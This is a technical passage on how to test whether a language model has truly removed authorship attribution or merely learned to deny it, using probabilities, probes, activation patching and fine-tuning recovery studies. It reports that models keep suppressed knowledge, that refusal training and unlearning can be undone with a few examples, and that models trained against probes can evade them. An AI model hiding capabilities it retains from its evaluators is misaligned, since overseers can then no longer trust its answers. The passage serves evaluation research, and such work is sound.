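Target authors are the people whose texts the developer used in the unlearning or refusal training. Suppose accuracy on them falls from 45% to 3%, while accuracy on held-out authors goes from 44% to 43%. The model has then stopped naming the target authors but can still name others, so the developer could truthfully say that the model no longer identifies the people on its list, but not that it removed authorship attribution.

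If accuracy on held-out authors also falls to 3%, the treatment affected something general. It may have removed the ability itself, or the model may have learned from the training examples to refuse every request for a name. To tell these apart, the tester needs refusal counts and the tests of weights and activations in later sections. A partial fall, say to 25%, would be harder to interpret. The treatment might have weakened the general ability a little, or it might have lowered accuracy only on held-out authors who resemble the targets.

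The comparison is fair only if the original model found the two groups equally easy to identify. Famous targets and obscure held-out authors would start from different accuracies and might respond differently to unlearning. It's best to make one list of authors whom the original model can name, pair them by accuracy, genre and text length, and randomly assign one of each pair to the unlearning data. An outside tester who arrives after unlearning can't assign authors at random and has to find the closest matches available.

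Comparison of supplied texts needs its own version of this test. A model that no longer has information about the targets should still match their posts to writing samples about as well as it does for people it never had information about. If it fails on the targets but succeeds with strangers, and the targets' texts were no harder to match before the treatment, that is strong evidence of suppression, because a model without information about the targets could not single them out.

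### How topic leakage inflates scores

A split by topic works only if the topics really differ. *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong, 2024) examines fan fiction, where a text's "topic" is the story it is based on. A random split could put texts based on *X-Men: Evolution* in the training data and texts based on *X-Men: The Movie* in the test data. The researchers call this topic leakage, because the two topics have different labels but overlapping characters and vocabulary.

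To reduce it, they averaged the embeddings of all the texts about each story and started with the story least similar to the rest. They then added stories one at a time, always choosing the one with the lowest leakage score

$$\ell_i = \operatorname{mean}(S_i)\times\max(S_i),$$

where $S_i$ is the set of similarities between story $i$ and the stories already chosen. The maximum is there to keep out a story that closely resembles just one of the others.

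They tested several methods on 70 stories chosen this way and on 70 chosen at random. One was a deliberately bad method that used only content words such as "dogs" and "garden", with common words like "the" and "and" masked. Its overall score, an average of four measures that run from 0 to 1, fell from 0.874 on random stories to 0.852 on dissimilar ones. The score for character n-grams barely changed, from 0.927 to 0.926. In this test, choosing stories at random therefore inflated scores only slightly, and mainly for the method that relied on topic.

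The remaining 0.852 is more worrying, because a method with no access to grammar still verified authors well on supposedly unrelated topics. Some leakage may have remained after the selection, or people's choice of content words may be a personal habit. Stropkay and colleagues' models also learned author-specific patterns from content words alone, so a tester can't assume that a topic split isolates style.

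Other benchmarks show larger effects. Miralles-González and colleagues tested LUAR on three tasks from 2023 that ask whether neighbouring paragraphs have the same author, with stricter control of topic in the second and third. One version of LUAR had F1 scores of 81%, 74% and 62%, while their own method, which uses a 24-billion-parameter language model, scored 78%, 70% and 68%. LUAR lost its lead by the third task, where topic could not help as it could in the first, though the tasks may also differ in other ways.

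A test in which topics reveal the author could also make unlearning look like a failure when it had removed the recognition of style and left only knowledge of topics. Pairs of texts on different subjects would test style better. *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank* (2025) applies this approach to training data, using a similarity filter to keep only same-author texts on dissimilar topics.

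The choice of authors can create a similar problem. In a study of 10,000 Reddit users, *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) reports that people who posted in only a few communities were highly distinctive, and the model gave the right author a probability of about 0.85. People active in more communities were less distinctive. They may adapt their style to each audience, or the people who posted in only a few communities may have been easier to identify because they kept to the same subjects. Either way, a test that uses only people from one forum will probably overstate how well a model can recognize a writer elsewhere.

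### Tests of other skills

If accuracy collapses on both target and held-out authors, the developer may have removed attribution or broken the model. The first check is to run general benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and reading comprehension. These have little in common with attribution, so large falls would point to general damage. This check should come before any recovery test, since a broken model can also seem resistant to recovery.

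Tests of skills closer to attribution are more informative, because some of these skills rely on the same processing. A treated model that still performs them well has probably kept part of what attribution requires.

| Skill | Overlap with attribution | What intact performance would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| General benchmarks | Little | The model is not broadly damaged |
| Finding copied wording | Little | The model can still compare texts for content |
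| Literary analysis of named authors | Some, through stored knowledge of the authors | The model still knows about these writers, though perhaps not their prose |
| Describing the style of a supplied text | Considerable | The features needed for comparison are still available |
| Finding a change of author within a document | Very high | The model can still compare styles |
| Imitating a supplied sample | Very high | The model can still use an author's style to predict text |

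Describing style can lead almost directly to an attribution. In an example from Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 had to decide whether the same person had written two film reviews. Given a simple prompt, it answered no, noting that one film was a teen comedy and the other a horror film. Given a prompt that listed features of style, it pointed to the remarks in parentheses and the sarcastic humor in both reviews and correctly concluded that they had the same author. If a treated model can list such shared habits accurately but responds that it cannot judge authorship, denial is a more likely explanation than removal.

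One kind of plagiarism check looks for a copied paragraph in a source, which requires matching words and ideas. Another looks for a paragraph in a student's essay that someone else seems to have written, with no source to compare. This second kind is authorship verification, so a developer who wants to keep it can't also remove the model's ability to judge whether supplied texts share an author. A treated model that still does this check well has not lost that ability.

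Imitation and attribution are mathematically linked because the probabilities that Miralles-González and colleagues use to score candidates are of the same kind as those that determine what a model writes when asked to copy a sample. A model that predicts an author's wording better after seeing her samples can imitate her to some extent, and anyone who can read its probabilities can use them to attribute her texts.

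Imitation is hard to score, however. *PersonalBench* tested how well Qwen 3, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, imitated 50 bloggers. On LUAR's similarity scale, two sets of posts by the same person averaged 0.756 and posts by different people averaged 0.626. The imitations averaged only 0.497 when compared with the intended blogger, so they resembled their targets less than a random human blogger did. They still scored higher than imitations of someone else, which averaged 0.459. A tester who looked only at the absolute score would conclude that the model could not imitate anyone. The useful measure is the difference in similarity scores between imitations of the right author and imitations of the wrong one, before and after treatment.

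Detecting AI-written text is another control, since it relies on style but doesn't involve naming a person. Desai and colleagues found that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were equally good at telling whether a human or an AI had written a text's prose, at about 93%. But Sol named only 22% of the ICML reviewers, against 49% for Opus, so a model can be excellent at detecting AI prose and much weaker at naming people. Naming the company whose model wrote a text seems more closely related to naming people. On texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, Opus named the right company 98% of the time and Sol 59%, and the five models tested ranked in the same order on this task as on the ICML reviews. Five models are too few to establish a link, and more capable models may just be better at both tasks. Still, if a treated model named no people but was as good as before at naming companies, it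 could probably still recognize style in general.

None of these studies ran such a set of tests on a model after an attempt to unlearn attribution. The overlaps in the table are inferred from what the tasks require, and a network might handle two similar tasks differently.

### How many texts a before-and-after test needs

When both models answer the same texts, only the texts on which they differ say anything about the change. Let $b$ be the share of texts that the original model gets right and the treated model gets wrong, and $c$ the share for which the reverse is true. The fall in accuracy is $b - c$. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

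$$n \approx \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{b+c} + 0.84\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2}\right)^2}{(b-c)^2}$$

texts. The share $c$ is rarely zero, because even an unchanged model gives different answers in different runs. In Desai and colleagues' repeated runs on Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 scored about 31% and swapped roughly a tenth of its successes for new ones from run to run, which makes $c$ about 3%.

| Fall in accuracy | Texts needed, same texts for both models | Texts needed per model, different texts |
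|---|---|---|
| 31% to 21% | 124 | 301 |
| 31% to 26% | 343 | 1,279 |
| 31% to 29% | 1,568 | 8,241 |

Using the same texts before and after removal cuts the number of texts needed by more than half for the largest fall in accuracy and by four fifths for the smallest. Some of Huang and colleagues' results are based on 30 texts, which would be far too few. Even if no text changed from wrong to right, at least six of the 30 would have to change from right to wrong, a fall of 20 percentage points, for an exact test to reach significance.

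These figures treat every text as independent. Texts by the same person are not, since a model that forgets a writer will probably fail on all of her texts. If each author contributes $m$ texts and the changes in the model's answers have a correlation of $\rho$ within an author, the tester has to multiply the sample by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With five texts per author and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so the number of texts in the middle row rises from 343 to 1,029, written by about 206 authors. One text from each of 343 authors would carry as much information. The 15,136 reviews in the ICML dataset average about 4.5 per person. With the same correlation, they would carry about as much information as 5,500 independent reviews, or fewer if some people wrote many more than others.

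Comparing the change in accuracy between target and held-out authors takes more texts than measuring it for one group, because both changes are uncertain. If accuracy falls by five percentage points for the target authors and stays the same for the held-out authors, and $c$ is 3% in both groups, the tester needs about 530 independent texts per group to detect the difference.

A detectable fall in accuracy still doesn't show that the ability was removed. The treated model has to do no better than a reference model, and failing to find a difference in a small sample doesn't establish this. The tester has to choose in advance how large an advantage would matter. Suppose that each model is right on about 2% of texts and that only one of them is right on 3%. Ruling out an advantage of more than two percentage points, with the same 80% chance of success and a one-sided 5% error rate, would take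 about 460 independent texts. Ruling out an advantage of more than one point would take four times as many.

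## Tests that read probabilities and internal activations

A test that records only a model's answers can miss an ability that the answers don't show. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives a mild example, in which nobody had tried to suppress the ability. Four commercial models judged whether German chat messages came from a person or an AI. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had written the AI messages, yet each labelled at most 14% of its own as AI. The models also rated their confidence, and Opus 4.6's ratings ranked an AI message above a human one 69–90% of the time, depending on the prompt. Guessing would give 50%, so the ratings reflected a difference that was mostly absent from the answers.

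One measurement uses the probabilities that the model assigns to a text, and another uses its activations as it processes the text. Unlike a confidence rating, neither requires the model to state an answer.

### How probabilities identify an author

Hu, Zheng and Huang (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Harnessing the Power of LLMs in Authorship Attribution*, never ask the model who wrote anything. For each candidate $a$, they build a prompt from a sample $t_a$ of that person's writing, the sentence "Here is the text from the same author:" and then the unsigned text $u$. They add up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of $u$:

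$$L_a = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid t_a,\ u_1, \dots, u_{i-1}).$$

If every candidate is equally likely at the outset, Bayes' rule turns these sums into a probability for each candidate:

$$P(a \mid u) = \frac{e^{L_a}}{\sum_b e^{L_b}}.$$

The candidate with the highest $L_a$ is the most likely author. The derivation assumes that each person's texts are independent draws from one personal distribution and that the sample is enough to identify that distribution. Neither assumption is quite true, since people write differently about different subjects, but the ranking can be right even if the probabilities are inaccurate.

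In one of their examples, the unsigned text is a review of a documentary about the French lawyer Jacques Vergès. Its log-probability was −958.41 after a sample by one reviewer and −964.51 after a sample by another. The difference is 6.1, and $e^{6.1}$ is about 446, so with only these two candidates the formula gives the first reviewer, who did write the review, a probability of 99.8%. The difference built up over about 320 words, with the author's sample making each word only about 2% more probable on average. The 99.8% is probably too high, because the formula treats the model's probabilities as an exact description of each writer.

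With ten candidates and one sample from each, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters picked the right film reviewer in 85 of 100 tests. With 50 candidates, it was right 76% of the time. The chat version's results are more relevant to denial. When the researchers asked it directly who had written a text, it was right 31% of the time for film reviews and 22% for blog posts. When they used its probabilities instead, it was right 79% of the time for both.

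Nobody had trained this model to withhold information about authors, so a 48-point gap between the results from a model's answers and those from its probabilities is not, by itself, evidence of suppression. The gap would be evidence of suppression if it were small before treatment and large afterwards.

The wording of the prompt also matters less than it does when a tester asks the model for an answer. The sentence linking the two texts raised accuracy from 70% to 85%, and four wordings of it all scored between 83% and 87%. By contrast, a change of wording more than doubled GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy in Huang and colleagues' tests.

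### When none of the candidates wrote the text

The one-shot style transfer method of Miralles-González and colleagues also scores a text by its log-probability, given one example of a candidate's style. In an open set, the method needs a single threshold for all texts, and it answers "none of these" when the top score falls below that threshold. Raw scores don't allow a single threshold because they also depend on a text's length, topic and genre.

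The researchers' solution is to standardize. For each unsigned text, they take the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores across all the candidates' samples and convert each candidate's score $s_a$ into

$$z_a = \frac{s_a - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

In this invented example, the scores are average log-probabilities per token, and each of the four candidates has one sample.

| Text | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 | Highest $z$ |
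|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | −2.10 | −2.30 | −2.32 | −2.28 | 1.7 |
| Post B | −1.60 | −1.62 | −1.58 | −1.64 | 1.3 |

Every candidate scores higher on post B than any candidate does on post A, but only because post B is easier to predict. Candidate 1 scores clearly higher than the others on post A, while all four score about the same on post B. With a threshold of 1.5, the test would attribute post A to candidate 1 and leave post B unattributed.

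On the open-set version of the 2019 fiction benchmark, this method reached 76% accuracy with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The best style embedding, a version of LUAR, reached 61% with the same standardization. The researchers chose the threshold on a small set of held-out texts. In a before-and-after test, the tester should choose the threshold separately for each model, because treatment can change the spread of the scores.

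Verification involves only one candidate, so there are no other candidates' scores to compare with. The researchers therefore also score the text after samples by ten other people, and subtract the highest of those scores from the candidate's. With this method, a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters had an average F1 score of 75% across eleven verification tests. The better of two methods that ask a Mistral model of the same size directly averaged 57%.

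### Replacing the sample with a name

Both methods supply samples of each candidate's writing, so they measure the comparison of supplied texts. A tester can adapt them to recognition from memory by giving the model a name instead. If $N(u)$ is a neutral version of the unsigned text, the benefit of knowing the name is

$$g_a = \log P(u \mid N(u),\ \text{name of } a) - \log P(u \mid N(u)).$$

The neutral version already reveals the text's topic, so the name should help mainly through what the model learned about that person's style. Suppose a blogger's name raises the log-probability of her posts by an average of 12 in the original model, 11 in the treated model and 1 in a reference model that never saw her work. The treated model would then still connect her name with her prose, even if it always answers "I can't tell".

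Neither research group tested names, so nobody knows how accurate this version would be. It is attractive because training a model to refuse or deny changes the model's replies to questions about authorship, but is less likely to change how a name affects its prediction of ordinary prose. Reading the probability of each name after the post is easier, but a name there is the model's answer, which denial training alters. The neutral version can also leave clues, since a programmer's name might make certain technical terms more probable. The tester should therefore compare that name with the names of people who write about the same topics.

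### Access, and distortion by later training

These tests require the log-probability of every token in a text the model didn't write. An interface that returns only the model's replies, or only the probabilities of the words the model generates, isn't enough. Hu and colleagues scored open-weight Llama models this way but tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only by asking them questions. A closed model's developer can run such a test much more easily than an outsider can.

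Chat training changes a model's probabilities to favor good replies, which makes the probabilities less useful for attribution. The table gives the percentage of film reviews that each Llama model attributed correctly when its probabilities were used to choose among ten candidate authors.

| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 80 | 68 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 88 | 79 |
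| Llama 3, 8 billion | 82 | 69 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 85 | 79 |

Each figure comes from 100 tests and has a standard error of about four points, so some of the individual differences could be due to chance. But the base version also did better in all four comparisons on blog posts. The proper comparison for a treated chat model is therefore the same chat model just before treatment, because a tester who used the base model instead might blame the treatment for a loss that ordinary chat training had caused.

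Unlearning can distort the probabilities much more. Gradient ascent and NPO work by making the unwanted texts less probable. Suppose a model trained this way assigns the Vergès review a log-probability of −1,458.4 after the true author's sample and −1,464.5 after the rival's. The review has become far less probable in both cases, but the difference is still 6.1, so the model still attributes the review to the true author. The tester should look at the differences between candidates, because the overall fall shows only that the training had some effect.

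### Training a probe

To build a probe, a tester runs texts by known writers through the model and records the activations at one layer. Each token has its own list of activations, often thousands of numbers long, so the tester usually averages the lists over the text or uses only the last token's list, which gives one vector per text. A linear probe is the same kind of classifier as the one for character n-grams, but it uses activations instead of counts. It scores each author by a weighted sum of the activations and picks the author with the highest score. Training the probe doesn't change the model.

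If each text has 4,096 activations and there are only 500 texts, a linear probe can fit almost any labels, including random ones, so its accuracy on the training texts is not evidence that the activations encode authorship. The probe has to be tested on new texts, preferably on new subjects. Hicke and Mimno (2025), in *Looking for the Inner Music*, held out a whole novel by each of 27 authors when they fine-tuned models to name the writer of a 20–50 word excerpt. All their methods did worse on the withheld novels than on unseen sentences from novels partly used in training. Splitting only by sentence would not have separated recognizing the author from recognizing the book. Laubrock similarly kept each human text and the AI versions derived from it on the same side of the split, so that no probe could succeed by recognizing the topic.

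A probe can also look for information other than style that could identify the author. *Explainable Authorship Identification in Cultural Heritage Applications* (2023) describes a probe that looks for a document's genre in an authorship model's activations. If the probe finds it, the model may be relying on genre to identify authors.

The tester then repeats the process at every layer of the original, treated and reference models. The table gives invented accuracies for ten target authors and a 32-layer network.

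| Layer | Original | Treated | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 45% | 45% | 44% |
| 16 | 78% | 77% | 56% |
| 24 | 85% | 80% | 58% |
| 32 | 83% | 40% | 57% |

Up to layer 24, authors can be identified from the treated model's activations almost as accurately as from the original model's. The reference model's activations give similar accuracy at layer 8 but much lower accuracy at layers 16 and 24. At the last layer, accuracy is lower for the treated model than for the reference model. This pattern suggests that training left most of the information in place and changed how the final layers use it. Successful removal should bring the treated model's accuracy close to the reference model's at every layer.

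Each model needs its own probe, because treatment can move information without erasing it. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) reports that a classifier could recognize an RMU-treated model from its activations, even on prompts unrelated to the unlearned material. A probe trained on the original model might fail on the treated one just because the activations have shifted. If the original probe works on the treated model, the information is still present, in much the same form.

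Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, show mathematically how activations can keep information that never reaches the answer. The output layer multiplies the activations by a matrix $W$ to get a score for each possible token, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose that there is a direction $v$ for which

$$Wv = \lambda\,(1, 1, \dots, 1).$$

Moving the final activations along $v$ adds the same amount to every token's score, so the probabilities don't change. If the final activations encoded a writer's identity along $v$, a probe could detect it, but that encoding would not affect the next token.

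Experiments also show that a little training can change a model's answers much more than its activations. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments to a model's fine-tuning data, each about whether a person or an AI had written a news text. This improved the model's answers on newspaper and textbook texts and reversed them on chat messages, while probe results on the text itself hardly changed. Training a model to deny that it recognizes a writer could plausibly also change its answers with little effect on its activations.

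### What a successful probe shows

A successful author probe doesn't show that the model can name anyone. Any model that represents text well will represent its style, and the probe learns which style belongs to whom from samples labeled by author. The probe could therefore work even for people who have never published anything.

Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, provide evidence for this objection. They probed four small text encoders for features such as word length, punctuation and the frequency of "the". Three had been trained to match texts by author, and the fourth had no authorship training. The probes worked almost equally well on all four, explaining between 57.5% and 58.0% of the variation in average word length, for example. But the encoders differed greatly at finding other texts by the same author,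 with recall in the first 20 results ranging from 12% to 50%, mainly because they compared texts in different ways. The researchers conclude that the models differed in how they used the features, although they note that their probes covered only a limited set.

Hicke and Mimno's results also show that a model can have information about named authors' styles but almost no ability to connect it with their names. Before fine-tuning, Flan-T5 XL correctly named the writer of only one of 8,181 excerpts, but its internal representations of words already differed from author to author. The fine-tuned version more often identified the authors whose words the original model had represented more distinctively (the correlation was about 0.57). These internal measurements did not use linear author probes. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters named the writers of 33% of the excerpts without fine-tuning,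 which Hicke and Mimno attribute to memorized novels.

Researchers have long worried that a probe might learn the task itself instead of finding information already in the model's activations. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a control task, the same kind of probe learns arbitrary labels, such as a random category for each word in the vocabulary. If it does almost as well on these as on the real labels, much of its success comes from its own capacity to memorize. Kulumba and colleagues cite the paper among work that questions what a probe's accuracy reveals.

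To check an authorship probe, a tester can shuffle the author labels across texts and retrain the probe. With ten authors, accuracy on new texts should then fall to about 10%. If it stays higher, the training and test sets may share copied passages. But this control doesn't resolve the main objection, because the activations do contain information about style, and a probe can detect it without relying on copied passages.

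A comparison with a reference model is more useful. In the invented table, the probe at layer 24 identified the target authors 80% of the time in the treated model and 58% in the reference model. General knowledge of English accounts for the 58%. If the two models are otherwise equally capable and the gap is smaller for writers neither model saw, the other 22 points suggest that the treated model retained something from training on the target authors' work. Even so, the treated model might distinguish these authors' styles more finely than the reference model but no longer connect them to names.

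A probe can test whether the model's activations for an unsigned text can be matched to its author's name. Let $h_t$ be the activations for the text and $e_a$ the activations for the name of author $a$. The probe is a matrix $M$, trained to bring $M h_t$ as close as possible to $e_a$ for several hundred well-known writers. The tester then applies it to a new post by a writer whose name and texts were not used to train the probe. If $M h_t$ is closer to the activations for her name than to those for the names of similar writers, the link between her writing and her name must come from the model, because the probe was not trained on either.

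Nobody seems to have tried this on authors. One weakness is that an economist's name and her blog posts may both activate "economics", so they could match even if the model doesn't recognize her style. All the names in the comparison should therefore belong to people in the same field. With arbitrary labels such as "author 1" and "author 2", even a perfect probe would not show whether the model connects the writing with a name.

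### Activation patching as a measure of depth

A third reply to the objection is to change the activations and see whether the model's answer changes. In activation patching, a researcher replaces some of a model's activations with those from another run or another model, then runs the remaining layers. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) use this method in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* to score how deeply unlearning has changed a model.

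Their method uses the original model, a reference model trained without the unwanted facts, and the treated model. All three read the same question and answer. At one layer, the researchers insert the reference model's activations into the original, at the positions from which it predicts the answer. They then measure how far the answer's average log-probability per token drops. A large drop $d_\ell^{\text{ref}}$ at layer $\ell$ means that the original model had information there that the reference model lacks. They repeat this with the treated model's activations to get $d_\ell^{\text{treated}}$. The share of the information erased at that layer is

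$$e_\ell = \frac{d_\ell^{\text{treated}}}{d_\ell^{\text{ref}}},$$

with values below 0 counted as 0 and values above 1 as 1. The Unlearning Depth Score is a weighted average over the layers where the reference model's activations caused a drop of more than 0.05:

$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_\ell d_\ell^{\text{ref}}\, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell d_\ell^{\text{ref}}}.$$

A score of 0 means the original model can still recover the answer from the treated model's activations, and a score of 1 means it can do so no better than from the reference model's activations.

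The next table shows one of their examples, in which the answer was "historical fiction" and the treatment had trained the model to prefer replies like "I don't know". The last column comes from a simpler method, the logit lens, which sends a layer's activations straight to the output layer to see which words they make most likely.

| Layer | Drop with reference activations | Drop with treated activations | Erased, by patching | Erased, by logit lens |
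|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 11% | 100% |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 11% | 100% |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 23% | 100% |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 25% | 25% |

Across all the relevant layers, the logit lens gave a score of 0.80 and patching gave 0.21. The treatment had changed the form of the activations enough that the output layer could no longer reliably decode them, but the original model's later layers still could.

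The researchers checked the measure on 30 models that had trained on the facts and 30 that had not. If one model is drawn from each group, the depth score ranks them correctly 97% of the time, compared with 93% for the logit lens. A cutoff of 0.77 separated the groups best. The researchers also scored 150 models treated with eight unlearning methods. In one model that had learned to answer "I don't know", yes-or-no questions scored 0.62 on average, but questions whose answer was a person's name scored only 0.025. The second average comes from just 15 questions, but it is what one would expect if the model had learned to say it didn't know without forgetting the names.

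Patching is less open than probing to the objection raised against probes. It uses the original model, which could already produce the answer, to decode the activations, so no classifier has to learn to match styles with authors. Information that any competent model would have is also present in the reference model, so it doesn't count as something to erase.

These results all concern facts about invented authors, such as the titles of their books, not writing style. To adapt the method, a tester could give the models an unsigned post followed by a cue for its author's name, and measure how patching changes the probability of the right name. The tester would need posts that the original model can attribute, access to the weights of all three models, and a reference model with the same architecture. A tester without a reference model could still use the second stage alone. It ranked the 150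 models almost exactly as the full score did (rank correlation 0.994), but it can't show how large a drop would amount to removal.

A high depth score isn't conclusive either. Lee and colleagues warn that because the score is capped at 1, it can't distinguish clean removal from damage that makes the model's activations unreadable. The ability to compare supplied texts is even harder to test this way because there is no stored answer to look for.

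### Why a failed linear probe does not prove removal

A linear probe finds only information that it can read as a weighted sum of activations. Suppose two activations can each be 1 or −1. The blogger's posts always give them the same sign, (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and her rival's posts always give them opposite signs. No straight line separates the two writers, so a linear probe can't tell them apart reliably. But multiplying the two activations gives 1 for the blogger's posts and −1 for the rival's, and the later layers of a network can learn to do something similar.

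Reisizadeh and colleagues found that this limitation matters in practice. Earlier tests with linear probes had suggested that RMU removed dangerous knowledge from a model's activations. The researchers instead trained a decoder at each layer to write out whole answers, using some of the questions about the unlearned material for training and the rest for testing. The decoders recovered substantial information from models treated with RMU and with other methods. For example, when asked what year the television presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, a model treated with NPO answered 2004, while the decoder at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005.

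*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) shows even more clearly that a probe's results can differ from what a model can do. A linear probe learned to distinguish a text the model had memorized from a paraphrase of the same length and style. When the researchers deleted the direction the probe was reading, the signal at that layer collapsed, but the model kept reciting the text. A probe uses one direction at each layer, and the model may have the same information in other directions.

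A probe may also miss the ability because of which activations it reads or how it combines them. Averaging over all the tokens discards their order, which can make it harder to distinguish texts that use the same words in a different sequence. Laubrock swapped activations between versions of a model from different stages of training and found that, from the middle layers onward, the change in its answers came from the positions after the text, where the model processes the question and prepares to answer. A model might likewise retrieve an author's name only when asked for it, in which case a probe that reads only the activations for the text would find nothing.

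Information that a probe finds can still help predict whether someone could recover it from the model. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) reports strong correlations between the knowledge left in unlearned models' activations and the success of later attacks on them. The models came from several families and had up to 7 billion parameters. But the correlation might not hold for a model trained to defeat a particular probe. Reisizadeh and colleagues propose training a model against decoders at several layers at once, which did make forgotten material harder to recover. After such training, a tester should use probes of a different design, because the model was trained to make the original ones fail.

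More powerful probes miss less, but they can also learn more of the attribution task by themselves. A large decoder trained on a blogger's signed posts may learn to recognize her from the activations of any good model, including a reference model. The tester therefore has to use the same decoder and training texts on the treated model and the reference model, and measure how much sooner the decoder succeeds on the treated one.

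## Fine-tuning tests for recovery of the ability

Unlike probes and patching, a recovery test changes the treated model's weights by fine-tuning it. If the lost ability returns quickly, that suggests the weights still held it, but fine-tuning can also teach the ability anew. For example, if a model can name a blogger as the author of her writing after training on her signed posts, the training may have uncovered an existing link between her name and her writing or created a new one.

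### Training on some facts and testing on others

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes a test that separates recovery from new learning. It starts from a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948, but imagine that it had been 1949 and that the model had learned that instead. If unlearning truly removes the answer, the final weights should come out the same in both cases, apart from random variation. With $Y$ for the true answer, $\theta$ for the trained weights and $U(\theta)$ for the weights after unlearning, the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the true answer must be zero:

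$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0.$$

If unlearning fully removed the facts, someone who studied the weights would learn nothing about the answer. Nobody can calculate how much information about the answer remains in a large model's weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by trying to recover the facts.

In one test, evaluators randomly split a set of facts that the developer has unlearned into two groups, fine-tune the model on the first group and test it on the second. The facts have to be independent, so that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the others. For example, learning that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 gives no clue to when Pac-Man came out. If a model can give Pac-Man's release date again after training on the fact about Juan Carlos, the date must already have been in its weights. This test can work because unlearning may train a model to fail on a certain kind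 of question in general. Fine-tuning on the first group of facts reverses that, so the model can recall the second group too.

The main experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and three sets of facts from its pretraining: dates of twentieth-century events, exam questions on many subjects, and questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. To keep the hazardous questions independent, the researchers discarded those that tested a skill or resembled one another, which left 785 of 3,260. Each run used 628 facts for fine-tuning and 157 for testing. In the developer's role, the researchers unlearned the facts using plain sentences, but they fine-tuned and tested the model with multiple-choice questions, because unlearning is supposed to remove a fact and not just one way of stating it.

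The researchers tried three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on material the model should retain, and training on wrong answers. They set the strength of each so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%. After fine-tuning, the unlearned models' scores on the test facts were at least 88% of the original model's score after the same fine-tuning. Even when the researchers applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on other material dropped to 25%, fine-tuning restored most of the dates.

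The exception was a set of random birth years for invented people, which the model had learned through extra fine-tuning before the unlearning. RMU again hid the information without removing it, but with the other two methods, the unlearned model recovered less than 35% of the original's accuracy. Full removal would give a similar result, since a model that had never learned the birth years still reached 31.2% after the same fine-tuning, mostly by guessing among the choices.

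Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in a late round of fine-tuning are stored more superficially in the model and are easier to erase. Successfully unlearning invented writers would therefore not show that the same method works on real writers whom the model learned to recognise in pretraining. Invented writers are still appealing for tests, because a developer who makes up 200 bloggers and trains a model to recognise them knows exactly what the model should lose when they are unlearned.

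The birthday result also depended on whether the data contained duplicate names. In an earlier version of the experiment, a few names accidentally appeared twice with different birthdays, and fine-tuning did recover the information. Replacing the duplicates eliminated most of the recovery for two of the three methods.

### Recovery from very little or unrelated data

Fine-tuning can undo both unlearning and refusal training. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, using Zephyr, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. They took one version treated with the unlearning method RMU and another treated with the unlearning method NPO, and trained a third to prefer refusals to correct answers on the same hazardous topics. On multiple-choice questions, they counted the most probable of the four options as the model's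 answer, to keep refusals from hiding its knowledge.

The original model was right on 64.4% of the biology questions. The table shows accuracy in percent after each treatment and after fine-tuning.

| | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuned on 5 examples of the removed material | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Fine-tuned on 10 examples of other material | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |

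The "other material" did not contain the knowledge the questions tested, so ten examples of it could hardly have taught the answers. With 1,000 such examples, all three models recovered fully. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Cooper Stickland, 2024) likewise found that training on unrelated data almost completely restored what RMU and another unlearning method had suppressed.

RMU was the easiest treatment to undo here, easier than refusal training. A method's name is therefore a poor guide to how thoroughly it removes an ability, and a developer's report of having "unlearned" authorship attribution is no better evidence of removal than a report of having trained the model to refuse.

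These experiments removed facts and hazardous knowledge, so applying their results to attribution requires inference. The inference is fairly safe for refusal, because one general behavior can make a model refuse to name any author, and a few examples might undo it. It is less safe for the link between a name and a way of writing. That link is spread over many small preferences in wording, so it may weaken or return differently from a fact such as a date.

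### The recovery share

A simple way to express recovery is as a share of what the treatment took away. If $a_0$ is the original model's accuracy, $a_u$ its accuracy after unlearning and $a_f$ its accuracy after fine-tuning, then

$$\text{recovery share} = \frac{a_f - a_u}{a_0 - a_u}.$$

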